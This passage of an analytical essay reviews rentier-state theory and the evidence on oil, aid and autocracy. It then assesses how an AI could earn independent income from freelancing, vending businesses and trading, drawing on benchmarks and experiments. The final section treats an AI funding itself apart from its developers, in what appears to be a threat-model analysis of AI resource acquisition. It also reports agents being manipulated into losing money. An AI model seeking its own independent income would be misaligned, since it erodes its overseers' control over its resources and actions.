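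Mobutu had both kinds of outside income. Zaire held about 15 per cent of the world's copper deposits, along with diamonds, zinc and gold, and these would pass to whoever governed next. Much of his foreign money was closer to F. Foreign Policy In Focus, a think tank critical of American foreign policy, estimates that the CIA gave him nearly $150 million in bribes and secret payments between 1962 and 1991. It also counts $1.03 billion in American development aid to his government and $227 million in military assistance.

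The Los Angeles Times article *Legacy of Guile, Greed and Graft* reports that until the late 1980s Mobutu was receiving 70 million dollars a year, nearly half of all American aid to sub-Saharan Africa. In return he helped arm the American-backed rebels in neighbouring Angola. Acemoglu and colleagues define F to cover aid like this, which a ruler receives because his foreign policy suits the donor. Aid that would continue whoever governed belongs in Z.

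Zaire's poverty made the money go further. In the example, the F that the ruler needs at β = 0.6 is always about 16 per cent of what the country would produce without taxes, so a given sum covers more of that need in a poor country than in a rich one. Mobutu's policies kept Zaire poor. By 1992 income per person was less than half its level at independence in 1960.

After the cold war Western governments cut their aid, and in June 1994 the International Monetary Fund suspended Zaire. Mobutu had by then legalised opposition parties. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bungle in the Jungle*, he played hundreds of them against one another, and many were fronts for his own side. Zaire had seven prime ministers in seven years. This supports the idea that a ruler can lose much of his F and stay in power, although Mobutu also regained some standing abroad in 1994, partly because France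 saw him as an ally.

By April 1997 Mobutu seemed to have run out of cash, according to diplomats and Zairean sources cited in *Mobutu's fall from riches to rags* (Rupert and Ottaway, 1997). He lost power that year to a rebellion with crucial support from the armies of Rwanda and Uganda, as *Mobutu's Zaire* describes in detail. The model can't account for this, because in it only the ruler's own subjects can remove him. Bribing the herders won't stop a foreign army, which doesn't need their agreement.

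Rafael Trujillo ruled the Dominican Republic for almost as long as Mobutu held power, though he had no great mineral wealth and little foreign aid. He too moved officials around constantly, and he kept resignation letters that they had signed but not dated. Some arrived at work to find that he had filled in the date. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the country's poverty made it cheap for him to buy support. But in their model, poverty helps only a ruler with outside income. For a ruler who relies on taxes, a poorer country requires a smaller bribe but also yields less tax to pay it with, and the two effects cancel out.

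Their other explanation, that no traditional elite was left to resist him, is more convincing. By the end of his rule, about 60 per cent of the workforce depended on him directly or indirectly, so he could reward and punish people with very little help from abroad.

### What the ruler must be able to do

In the model, the ruler is secure because he can make a counteroffer. To do that, he has to hear about the challenge before the second group commits itself and have time to respond. This is one reason plotters keep their plans secret.

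If the ruler could not respond, the herders would compare the taxes he had announced with life under democracy, and they would join any revolt if he taxed both groups. He could still survive by permanently favouring one group. If he left the herders untaxed and gave them half of Z in every period, they would have nothing to gain from a revolt, and he could tax the farmers at 50 per cent. But in the example with β at 0.6 and F at 0.3125, his income would fall from 0.81 to 0.56 because he would have to buy the herders' loyalty in every period.

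Even a ruler able to make counteroffers can do better by keeping permanent favourites. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a group will propose a revolt whenever it expects the other to agree, but a group that is already as well off as it would be under democracy has no reason to. If β is 0.9 and there is no outside income, their policy taxes both groups at less than 3 per cent and raises about 0.05. The ruler could collect about 0.25 by taxing the farmers at 50 per cent, leaving the herders untaxed and giving them a token payment. Very patient subjects may therefore restrain him less than the model suggests.

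Both methods work only if the ruler can treat the groups differently. If he had to offer everyone the same terms, the farmers would share in any bribe he paid to the herders. They would then gain by threatening a revolt, and he would face one in every period. Ethnic and regional divisions made it easy for Mobutu to favour or punish particular people. A ruler has fewer ways to do this in a country where the groups live among each other and do the same work.

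It also matters which group he has to buy. Suppose that the farmers are 20 per cent more productive than in the example and the herders 20 per cent less. At β = 0.6, the F he needs to tax both at the maximum rises from 0.3125 to 0.65. The farmers have more to gain from a democracy that doesn't tax them, and the herders yield less money to bribe them with. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this is why Botswana, with its powerful cattle owners, and Mauritius, with its sugar planters, escaped kleptocracy. (The paper's abstract states the result the wrong way round, saying that inequality makes kleptocracy more likely.)

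However, this result depends on the order of moves. If the ruler could wait until both groups had agreed to revolt and then choose which one to bribe, he would choose the poorer one, and inequality might help him.

A ruler may also profit from division without paying anybody. *Beyond divide and rule* (De Luca, Sekeris and Vargas, 2018) models a weak ruler who lets ethnic groups fight each other. The fighting reduces the production he can tax, but it frees resources he can use to raise the tax rate. Large natural resources strengthen his incentive to allow the fighting, especially if some groups have far more than others.

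Finally, the herders have to believe the offer. The model assumes that the ruler pays what he promised once they have refused to join the revolt, but by then the danger has passed and he would rather keep the money. A ruler who has broken his word before might have to pay in advance, but then the herders could take his money and join the revolt anyway.

Two of the three economists behind the kleptocracy model later took this problem much more seriously. In *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005) argue that politicians' promises of cash are not credible, because a politician has no reason to pay once he has won. A government job is more credible because he can give it to a supporter before the contest, and it is hard to take away afterwards. A rival would fire the supporter, who therefore has good reason to want his patron to win. On this account,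 a ruler's outside income would buy him more support as salaries than as promises of cash.

### When staying in office is worth more

Robinson and colleagues also show that rents give a ruler a stronger motive to pay for support. In the kleptocracy model, a threatened ruler offers everything he has for one period, and he survives if that is enough. In Robinson and colleagues' model, staying in office is uncertain, and the ruler decides how much to spend on improving his chances. The more money he expects to control if he stays, the more it is worth spending to stay.

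Robinson, Torvik and Verdier first published the argument with a detailed model of how politicians and workers bargain over wages. Their later note, *Political foundations of the resource curse* (2013), corrects an error in that model, which had counted the cost of losing a government job for people who never held one. The original solution no longer holds once this is corrected. The note gets the same results from a simpler model, but only by assuming that each extra government job improves the ruler's chance of staying in office, which the earlier paper had tried to derive from people's behaviour.

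In the simpler model there are two periods, with a contest for office between them. The ruler hires people up to the point where

(1 + Π) × W = Π′ × (P − WG)

G is the number of government jobs he hands out and W is the wage. Π is his chance of staying in office, and Π′ is how much one more job adds to that chance. P is the resource income he would control in the second period, and he would have to pay the wage bill WG out of it. The left side is the expected cost of another job, because he pays the wage now and pays it again if he stays in office. The right side is the job's value to him.

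Suppose the ruler has an even chance of staying in power for a second period, and another thousand jobs would cost 1 million dollars a period. He would pay for the second period only if he stayed, so the expected cost is 1.5 million. If the jobs raised his chance of staying by one percentage point, they would be worth paying for as long as he expected to keep more than 150 million in the second period if he stayed. If a lasting rise in the oil price increased the amount he expected to keep to 300 million, jobs that raised his chance by only half a point would cover their expected cost.

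A temporary boom has the opposite effect. The ruler extracts more oil while the price is high and leaves less in the ground, so the second period is worth less to him and he hires fewer people. His spending on patronage therefore depends mainly on the income he expects later. The kleptocracy model doesn't make this distinction. In that model, F and Z are the same in every period, and the pivotal group cares only about how much the ruler can pay out now.

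F and Z both give the ruler a reason to stay in office, because he loses them if he is removed. Unlike F, Z also gives rivals more reason to try to replace him, because whoever takes over will receive it. Aid that only the present ruler can receive makes him keener to stay without making his office more attractive to anyone else.

Robinson and colleagues extend the argument to dictators, who can also win supporters with jobs. In Nigeria, the military ruler General Gowon sharply raised public sector pay during the oil boom of the 1970s. Commentators saw this as an attempt to stay in power by sharing the oil money with an important part of the population. In copper-rich Zambia, where the ruling party banned its rivals in 1972, public employment grew by 7.2 per cent a year between 1966 and 1980, while private employment shrank by 6.2 per cent a year. Both cases fit the theory, although governments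 with more money may also hire more people for reasons other than staying in power.

This hiring can leave a country poorer despite its resources, because it moves people out of more productive work. In the model, whether it does depends on how easily the ruler can turn jobs into support. Robinson and colleagues point to Botswana, where stronger institutions limited what politicians could do with money from minerals. If officials have to hire on merit, the ruler can no longer use government jobs to buy support, even if he wants to stay in office just as badly.

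## What oil and aid have done for rulers in practice

Most governments that live on oil are autocratic, but many were autocratic before they found oil. To find out whether the money keeps them autocratic, researchers have compared them with countries without oil, with their own past, and with places that received extra money more or less by chance. The results have depended a good deal on which comparison researchers used.

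### Oil states and other states

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the score varied with oil wealth when other factors stayed the same. Those factors included income per head, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's score five years earlier.

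By his estimate, a country whose fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of GDP, like Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s, scored 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Equal dependence on other minerals was associated with a score 2.1 points lower. Exports of food and other crops were not associated with a lower score. This fits the idea of a rentier state, because farming employs many people and the money from it goes mostly to private owners.

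The result for minerals has not held up. Ross (2015) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concluded that petroleum is the only resource consistently linked to less democracy.

A discovery of oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Ross calculated the combined effect for a country of 20 million people that finds a field producing 10 billion dollars of oil a year. The country's democracy score falls by 0.93 points over five years if income per head was 800 dollars before the discovery, but by only 0.16 if it was 8,000 dollars. This may be why oil did no visible harm to democracy in Norway or Britain.

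He also tested how oil has this effect by adding possible explanations to the regression and seeing how much the estimate for oil shrank. It shrank by 17 per cent when he added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on incomes, profits, goods and services, by 7 per cent for government consumption, and by 6 per cent for military spending. Low taxes, big budgets and well-funded armies each seem to matter a little, but most of the link between oil and autocracy remained unexplained. The measures were crude, and national accounts do not list a ruler's spending on patronage separately. The effect of taxes also disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead, which suggests that people respond to a new tax quickly or not at all.

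### Oil states and their own past

Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil. Anyone who compares it with a democracy that has no oil may blame oil for a difference that is much older than the oil exports. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, so that its permanent features can't affect the result. Ross tried this in 2001 and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

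In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies covered too few years and mistook lasting differences between countries for effects of their resources. Using data going back to 1800, they found that changes in a country's oil income did not lead to changes in how democratic it was, and they concluded that there was no general resource curse.

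But comparing a country with its own past can also mislead. Suppose an autocracy finds oil in 1970 and is still an autocracy in 2000. Its score has not changed, so oil appears to have done nothing. If similar countries without oil held free elections in the meantime, oil may be the reason this one did not.

In *The Big Oil Change*, a 2012 reply published in a journal in 2014, Andersen and Ross objected that Haber and Menaldo had not tested the best-supported claim, that high oil income helps existing autocracies survive. They also argued that the effect began only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the oil rent in poorer countries, but governments then nationalised the industry and collected the rent themselves. When Andersen and Ross allowed for a difference between the years before and after 1980, Haber and Menaldo's finding of no curse disappeared.

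Other work described in Ross's 2015 review supports this timing. Between 1960 and 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it. Joseph Wright and colleagues found that oil wealth deterred transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They also found that a critical part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. Ross was a party to this dispute, unlike Wright's group.

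The nationalisations support one of Beblawi's requirements for a rentier state, that the government be the main recipient of the rent. Oil is of limited use to a ruler if a foreign company keeps most of the money. Ross cites a similar finding for diamonds. In a study by Andersen and Silje Aslaksen, diamonds from kimberlite, a rock that companies mine with heavy equipment, helped authoritarian rulers stay in office. Alluvial diamonds, which are much harder to guard because people can dig them out of river gravel by hand, could shorten those rulers' time in office.

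The timing is consistent with the nationalisations being the cause but does not prove it, because other things also changed around 1980. The cold war may have blocked many transitions to democracy, and in the years when few autocracies of any kind were opening up, there were fewer transitions for oil to prevent.

How long the money lasts also matters. Studies that look at both the level of oil income and recent changes in it find that high levels hinder democracy, while short-term increases have no consistent effect. In Brazil, a sudden increase in local oil revenue helped mayors win the next election but not the one after. Robinson and colleagues' theory of patronage predicts something like this after a temporary boom. A ruler may also need years to build a party, a payroll or a savings fund to distribute the money.

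Dictators may also find or pump more oil than other rulers, which would link oil to dictatorship even if oil didn't keep them in power. Ross thinks any such bias would make a curse harder to detect, because companies prefer to explore where their investment is safe. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as the developing world. His argument is sound for discoveries and production, but less so for the measure he used in 2001, oil exports as a share of GDP. A poor country exports oil that a rich one would burn at home, so this measure makes poor countries look more oil-rich than they are.

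### Every kind of money except taxes

Besides taxes, governments can get money from foreign aid, profits from state companies (including oil companies), fees, fines and borrowing. Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, combined these sources and measured the total by subtracting taxes from government spending. This revenue covered 27 per cent of spending on average, and 77 per cent in Bahrain.

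Morrison expected non-tax revenue to stabilise democracies as well as dictatorships. In the theory he used, the main threat to a dictatorship is poor citizens who want more from the state, and non-tax revenue lets it spend more on them. The threat to a democracy is a coup by rich people who resent their taxes, and this revenue lets the government tax them less.

He tested this on 104 countries between 1973 and 2001, counting a move of at least three points on a scale from −10 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) as a regime change. If a government falls from the top tenth of the sample in untaxed money per head to the bottom tenth, the risk of a regime change rises by 132 per cent for a dictatorship with a score of −7 and becomes nearly 13 times as high for a democracy with a score of 7. A less extreme fall, from the 75th percentile to the middle of the sample, raises the risk by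 30 per cent for the dictatorship and 125 per cent for the democracy.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that outside money gave leaders with large coalitions no protection. Their finding is compatible with Morrison's because they studied leaders, whereas Morrison studied regimes. A democracy that can easily pay its bills may last for decades while its voters keep replacing presidents.

Morrison looked separately at aid, income from state companies, and the remaining money, which includes borrowing, and found that each was associated with greater stability. He concluded that the source makes no difference, but his estimates differ greatly in size. A dollar of aid per head was associated with roughly 11 times as large a reduction in risk as a dollar from state companies. The estimate for aid is imprecise, and most aid goes to poor countries, where a dollar buys more. Still, the difference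 is compatible with Acemoglu and colleagues' claim that income which ends with the ruler protects him better than income his successors inherit. It does not test that claim, because Morrison did not distinguish aid that depended on a particular ruler from aid that would have continued without him.

Donors and lenders may also withdraw when they expect a government to fall, which would produce the same pattern even if the money had no effect. Morrison used the amount of money each government received the year before, and accounted for the regime's age and earlier upheavals. These precautions reduce the problem, but a bank deciding whether to lend has information about a government's prospects that they don't capture.

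Morrison then found that democracies with more non-tax revenue collected less tax on incomes and profits, while dictatorships with more of it spent more on health, education, housing and welfare. His estimates imply that in a dictatorship, a lasting extra dollar of non-tax revenue per head was eventually associated with about 38 cents more of this spending. These results follow partly from how he set up the tests. He defined non-tax revenue as spending minus taxes. For democracies he held total spending constant, so more non-tax revenue had to mean less tax of some kind. For dictatorships he held taxes constant, so it had to mean more spending on something. However, both relationships kept the same direction when he controlled only for income per head.

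The spending result makes the average dictatorship in Morrison's sample look more like Oman than Mobutu's Zaire. But when he looked at income from state companies separately, he found no clear lasting link with social spending. Rulers seem to have shared aid more reliably than company profits, perhaps because donors insisted on it.

### Money that goes to families

Remittances, the money that migrants send home, fall outside Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, but they can still free part of a government's budget. Suppose a government spends 40 million dollars a year on clinics and 60 million on rewarding its supporters. Families then receive money from abroad and spend 10 million of it on private doctors. Although the government receives none of the remittances, it can now move 10 million from clinics to its supporters and leave people with about as much health care as before.

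Faisal Ahmed tested this argument in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012), using data on aid, remittances and government survival in 97 countries. He found that governments in more autocratic countries were less likely to lose power if the country received more of this money. To check whether the money was the cause, he used changes in the price of oil. When oil is expensive, Gulf states give more aid and employ more migrants, so poor Muslim countries without oil receive more money for reasons unrelated to how secure their governments are. The results were similar. However, oil prices can also affect a poor country in other ways, such as through the cost of fuel imports.

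Jordan's experience in the 1980s fits the argument. Foreign aid and remittances both fell, and, according to a study by Laurie Brand that Ross cites, demands for political representation grew. Because aid and remittances fell together, this case doesn't show how much the remittances mattered.

Remittances may also weaken a ruler. A family that lives on a son's wages in Kuwait has less to lose if it offends the official who hands out government jobs. A ruler can redirect aid or oil revenue from one group to another, but he can't easily stop a son from sending money to his mother. Remittances reduce what the government needs to spend on welfare, but they may also make its bribes less effective.

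### Extra money for Brazilian mayors

National governments differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of money. Brazil's municipalities are more alike, and the federal government gives them money according to population brackets, so a town just above a threshold receives noticeably more than a town just below it. In a 2013 study, Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini used these thresholds to compare towns that were otherwise much the same. They measured corruption from federal audits of randomly chosen municipalities rather than from rumours or public perceptions.

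Ross reports that a 10 per cent increase in transfers raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points. Mayors who received the extra money were also more likely to win re-election, and the candidates for mayor were less educated. A mayor whose budget grows can steal the increase and still provide last year's services, so voters may see little reason to remove him.

The money in that study came from the federal government, but Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied municipalities, also in Brazil, that received oil revenue. Recorded spending on public goods and services went up, but much of the money went missing. Ross counts seven studies of local windfalls in five countries, including Iran and the United States, and in all of them the money kept elected officials in office longer.

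This is the most convincing evidence that unearned money itself causes corruption. It is less useful for explaining why dictators survive, because a Brazilian mayor commands no army, can't ban the opposition, and has federal auditors checking his accounts. But if he still steals more when he has more to steal, a ruler whom nobody audits is unlikely to be more restrained. Evidence from autocracies supports this. Andersen and colleagues found that foreign deposits in tax havens rose when an autocracy's oil and gas rents rose, but not when a democracy's did. Acemoglu and colleagues' model would lead us to expect this of an oil field, which enriches a ruler even where it does not help him to raise taxes.

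### An Arabian exception?

Scholars still disagree about oil and dictatorship. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that most published studies report a curse but argue that these studies support one another less than one might expect from their number. Some test whether oil makes countries less democratic, others whether it helps autocracies survive, and others whether it stabilises governments of every kind. A country that stayed democratic with the help of oil is evidence against the first effect and for the third.

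Smith and Waldner think the curse, if there is one, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be counted. Small Gulf principalities such as Qatar became independent states partly because they had oil. Without it, a larger neighbour might have absorbed them. The data therefore include several tiny monarchies with oil, but not the ones without oil needed for comparison. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse.

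Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic while the Middle East's have stayed autocratic. Most African producers moved towards democracy and then stalled, and in South-East Asia some became democracies while others remained firmly authoritarian. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it. He argues that rich people in very unequal countries fear democracy because the poor majority may vote to take their property, and that oil revenue eases this fear by giving the majority something else to share out. Morrison expects untaxed money to protect democracies from coups for a similar reason.

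Arabia accounts for much of the global link between oil and autocracy, even in Ross's 2001 study, which started the debate. Treating the peninsula's seven states separately in that study reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60 per cent, though it remained significant. But autocracy has also lasted in oil-rich countries elsewhere. Ross's later review lists Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia among those that did not become democratic between 1960 and 2008. Smith and Waldner mention Mexico and Indonesia as major producers that did become democratic, but both have large populations and therefore modest oil income per head. No country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico made a successful transition in those years.

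Smith and Waldner argue more convincingly that a ruler's institutions and allies determine what oil does for him. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue and spent much of it on his army, but he lost power in the revolution of 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol attributed his weakness to his lack of an alliance with any independent social class. In earlier work, Benjamin Smith argued that oil strengthens an authoritarian regime if the regime already has a strong party or coalition when the boom begins, and is unlikely to otherwise. A ruler with money still needs an organisation that can tell him whom to pay and make sure the payments work.

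### Which effects hold up

The best-supported effect is on the survival of autocracies. In 2014 Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy that was robust and not trivially small. Ross reports that Wilson Prichard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year with better data on what governments receive from natural resources. Combining studies cannot remove an error that most of them share, and survivorship bias may be one. It is fairly safe to say that autocracies with a high and lasting oil income have been less likely to become democratic since about 1980, at least where the government itself collects the rent. Oil is probably the cause, but that is less certain, and the size of the effect outside Arabia is even more doubtful.

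There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Some researchers find that it stabilises democracies, others find no effect, and a few find that it protects rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers poor ones with weak institutions.

The causal evidence on corruption is stronger but comes from a narrower range of places. Local studies show that unearned money can make elected officials more corrupt. Comparisons between countries give mixed evidence on corruption and weak evidence on broader measures of how well a government works. Most of the apparent damage to institutions disappears when a study controls for the higher incomes that oil brings.

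Aid is the hardest case to judge. Morrison and Ahmed both found that it helps governments or regimes survive, while Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no significant effect on how long leaders stay in office. Part of the difficulty is that donors can attach conditions to aid or stop it. In the 1990s, some became less willing to support African governments that abused human rights. The political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, whom Morrison quotes, argues that losing the money made it harder for those rulers to keep paying their supporters. Aid may protect a ruler well while it lasts, but he has to keep the donor satisfied.

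## Money an AI could earn from services and trading

Oil and aid bring a ruler money for very little work. An AI without such income would have to earn money by selling services or trading, unless it stole. Customers already pay the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars a year for work that AI systems do. This shows that people will pay for such work, but the money belongs to the companies. An AI earning for itself would have to find its own customers and cover its own computing costs.

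### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether an AI could earn a living as a freelancer. It tests AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through a task by themselves, on 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace. The projects include jewellery designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and web apps. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

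When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8 per cent, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs' public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no result for Anthropic's later Opus 5, so the best current system may do better.

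An agent can complete projects that pass and still lose money. Scale Labs puts the average project at 632.60 dollars and 28.9 hours of human work, or about 22 dollars an hour. The evaluators let Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 spend up to 50 dollars on each project, and Fable 5 up to 150 because it costs more to run. Suppose each agent spent its whole budget every time and clients paid only for work that passed. Fable 5 would earn about 100 dollars for every 150 it spent, Opus 4.8 would earn 53 for every 50, and GPT-5.5 would earn 40 for every 50. Fable 5, the most capable of the three, would lose the most money and would need to pass on about 24 per cent of projects to break even.

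This estimate is rough. The agents often finished below the limit, so their real costs were lower. But half the projects were worth 200 dollars or less, and an agent that succeeded mainly on those would earn much less than the average suggests.

An agent could succeed more often by choosing jobs that suit it. In the first round of tests, most of the successes were in sound editing, logos and advertisements, reports and data retrieval. But agents judge their own work poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on earlier models agreed with those of the human evaluators. The automated judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. For one floor plan, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, unfinished shape. A client who opened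 the file would have noticed, and a freelancer whose work fails five times out of six soon has no clients left.

The projects also leave out much of a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that required dealing directly with the client, so no agent had to win a contract, ask what the client wanted or answer a complaint. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a high score on such well-defined, self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

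### Running a shop

Tests in which an agent runs a business cover more of this. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the startup Andon Labs, had AI models manage a simulated vending machine. Some runs ended strangely. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run, the model could not work out how to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business had closed. It then sent an emergency email about the fees it was still being charged.

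Models have become much steadier since then. In Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries go missing and customers want refunds. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with 11,182 dollars. That is a good return, but Epoch AI, a research institute, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about 63,000 dollars.

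Computing could take a large share of such earnings. The summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says the model's instructions set a price of $100 per million output tokens (the word fragments it writes). It puts a run at 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that price. TechFeed gives the same range without saying that all the tokens are output, and text a model reads is usually cheaper than text it writes, so the true bill may be far smaller. Still, one vending machine is a small business to support a large model.

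Simpler software may do the same work for less money. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents on a network of machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four did worse than a program that followed fixed rules about when to reorder.

Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius sell real snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase of the experiment, Project Vend, Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. In the second phase, the company used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent better tools, and added machines in New York and London. The Decoder reports that Claudius became profitable but that people could still manipulate it. The profit figure is Anthropic's own and is unaudited.

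Manipulation can quickly bankrupt a business like this. A similar kiosk in a newspaper's office started with 1,000 dollars, and according to Futurism, the agent running it ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The sums in these experiments are also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts sales from seven real machines at a little over 14,000 dollars, before costs.

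In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, a debit card and an account with 100,000 dollars, and told it to build a profitable shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, hired painters and interviewed staff. But people signed the lease and helped with the permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay.

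The shop was soon down about 13,000 dollars. Luna estimated that the shop had to bring in about 500 dollars a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. After four months the shop was down 62,000 dollars, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report. Rent of 7,500 dollars a month would explain about half of that. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

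Andon Labs set out to learn where agents fail, so an owner who cared more about profit might have got better results. Still, its agent lost money despite having a large budget, wide freedom to act and people to rescue it. Nobody seems to have published audited accounts of an agent that paid for its own computing out of its earnings. Promoters who claim that an agent has made money on its own are often talking about trading.

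### Trading

A trader needs an account and better guesses than other people's, but no shop, staff or satisfied customers. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six AI models 10,000 dollars each to trade cryptocurrency for just over two weeks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with 12,231 dollars and DeepSeek with 10,489. The other four lost between 42 and 59 per cent, and the six accounts together lost about 30 per cent.

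Nof1 then had eight models trade American technology shares in four contests lasting two weeks, again with 10,000 dollars for each model in each contest. The models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports an announcement by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, that the winner, Grok 4.20, had gained 12 per cent on average and made money in all four contests. If so, the other seven models made a profit in only two of their 28 attempts. Azhang says that anyone can verify the trades, but his company's business is helping the public to build trading agents. Even so, he told Bloomberg that the models "can't really make money by themselves" without a lot of supporting software and data.

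Luck could account for a result like Grok's. If a trader with no skill has an account that typically moves 40 per cent up or down in a year, it will typically move about 8 per cent in two weeks, because random movements grow with the square root of time. If eight such traders make unrelated bets, the luckiest will be up by about 11 per cent on average. Winning four contests adds less evidence of skill if all four ran over the same fortnight and in the same kind of shares, because they were then hardly independent trials. A trader with the same swings and a real advantage of 10 percentage points a year would need (2 × 40 ÷ 10)² = 64 years of results to pass the usual statistical test for a gain that isn't luck.

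The losses are harder to attribute to chance because so many of the models lost so much. Overtrading probably explains some of the losses. In one contest, Qwen placed 1,418 trades and Grok placed 158. If each trade was for 1,000 dollars and cost 0.1 per cent in fees and price differences, trading costs would have taken 14 per cent of Qwen's account in two weeks and less than 2 per cent of Grok's.

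Other contests have had similar results. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them, and that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made a profit in only two. If enough models take part, one would expect at least one to make money by luck.

AI models have done better at narrower forecasts. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and a few web searches, then asks them about company earnings. ChatGPT was right about the direction of earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025, but always guessing "up" would have done as well if 68 per cent of the estimates rose. A correct forecast also earns nothing if the share price already reflects it. Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, pay for forecasts more directly, but an AI trader would still have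 to beat the odds set by other people's bets, and it could win only as much as they were willing to stake.

AI may be better at trading than public contests suggest. The agents in them have less research than a hedge fund does and trade at worse prices. Successful traders also have good reason to keep quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no AI trading bot with a lasting advantage, but he expects it will be some time before outsiders hear about the first ones that work.

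Even an AI with a real trading advantage could not keep earning the same percentage as its account grew, because large purchases push up the price the buyer pays. If it could, a gain of 12 per cent every two weeks would turn 10,000 dollars into about 190,000 in a year and 25 billion in five. Suppose an AI correctly expects a share to rise by 1 per cent, and each million dollars it spends raises its average purchase price by 0.1 per cent. If it invests 1 million, it gains 0.9 per cent, or 9,000 dollars. With 5 million it gains 0.5 per cent, or 25,000 dollars, which is the most it can make. With 10 million it makes nothing. To earn more, it has to find more such opportunities, and rivals are looking for the same ones.

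The most successful traders have run into this limit. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies returned about 66 per cent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. Its managers still paid out profits to stop it from growing much beyond 10 billion dollars. Jane Street, one of the largest trading firms, took in more than 20 billion dollars from trading in 2024. Judging by these figures, one trader could probably earn at most tens of billions of dollars a year, though the limit rises as markets grow. That would be a lot of money for an AI, but it would have to win much of it from firms like Jane Street, which have fast connections, plenty of capital and AI systems of their own.

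### Why a profit is not yet rent

An AI could earn rent, meaning income beyond its costs, only by selling something scarce. Logos and bookkeeping wouldn't qualify if anyone could hire the same AI model to produce them. Customers would choose the cheapest seller, and sellers would cut their prices until they barely covered the cost of computing.

Competition can reduce what a model earns, as Vending-Bench Arena shows on a small scale by having several models run competing vending machines. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, well below the $11,182 it averaged when it had the market to itself. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

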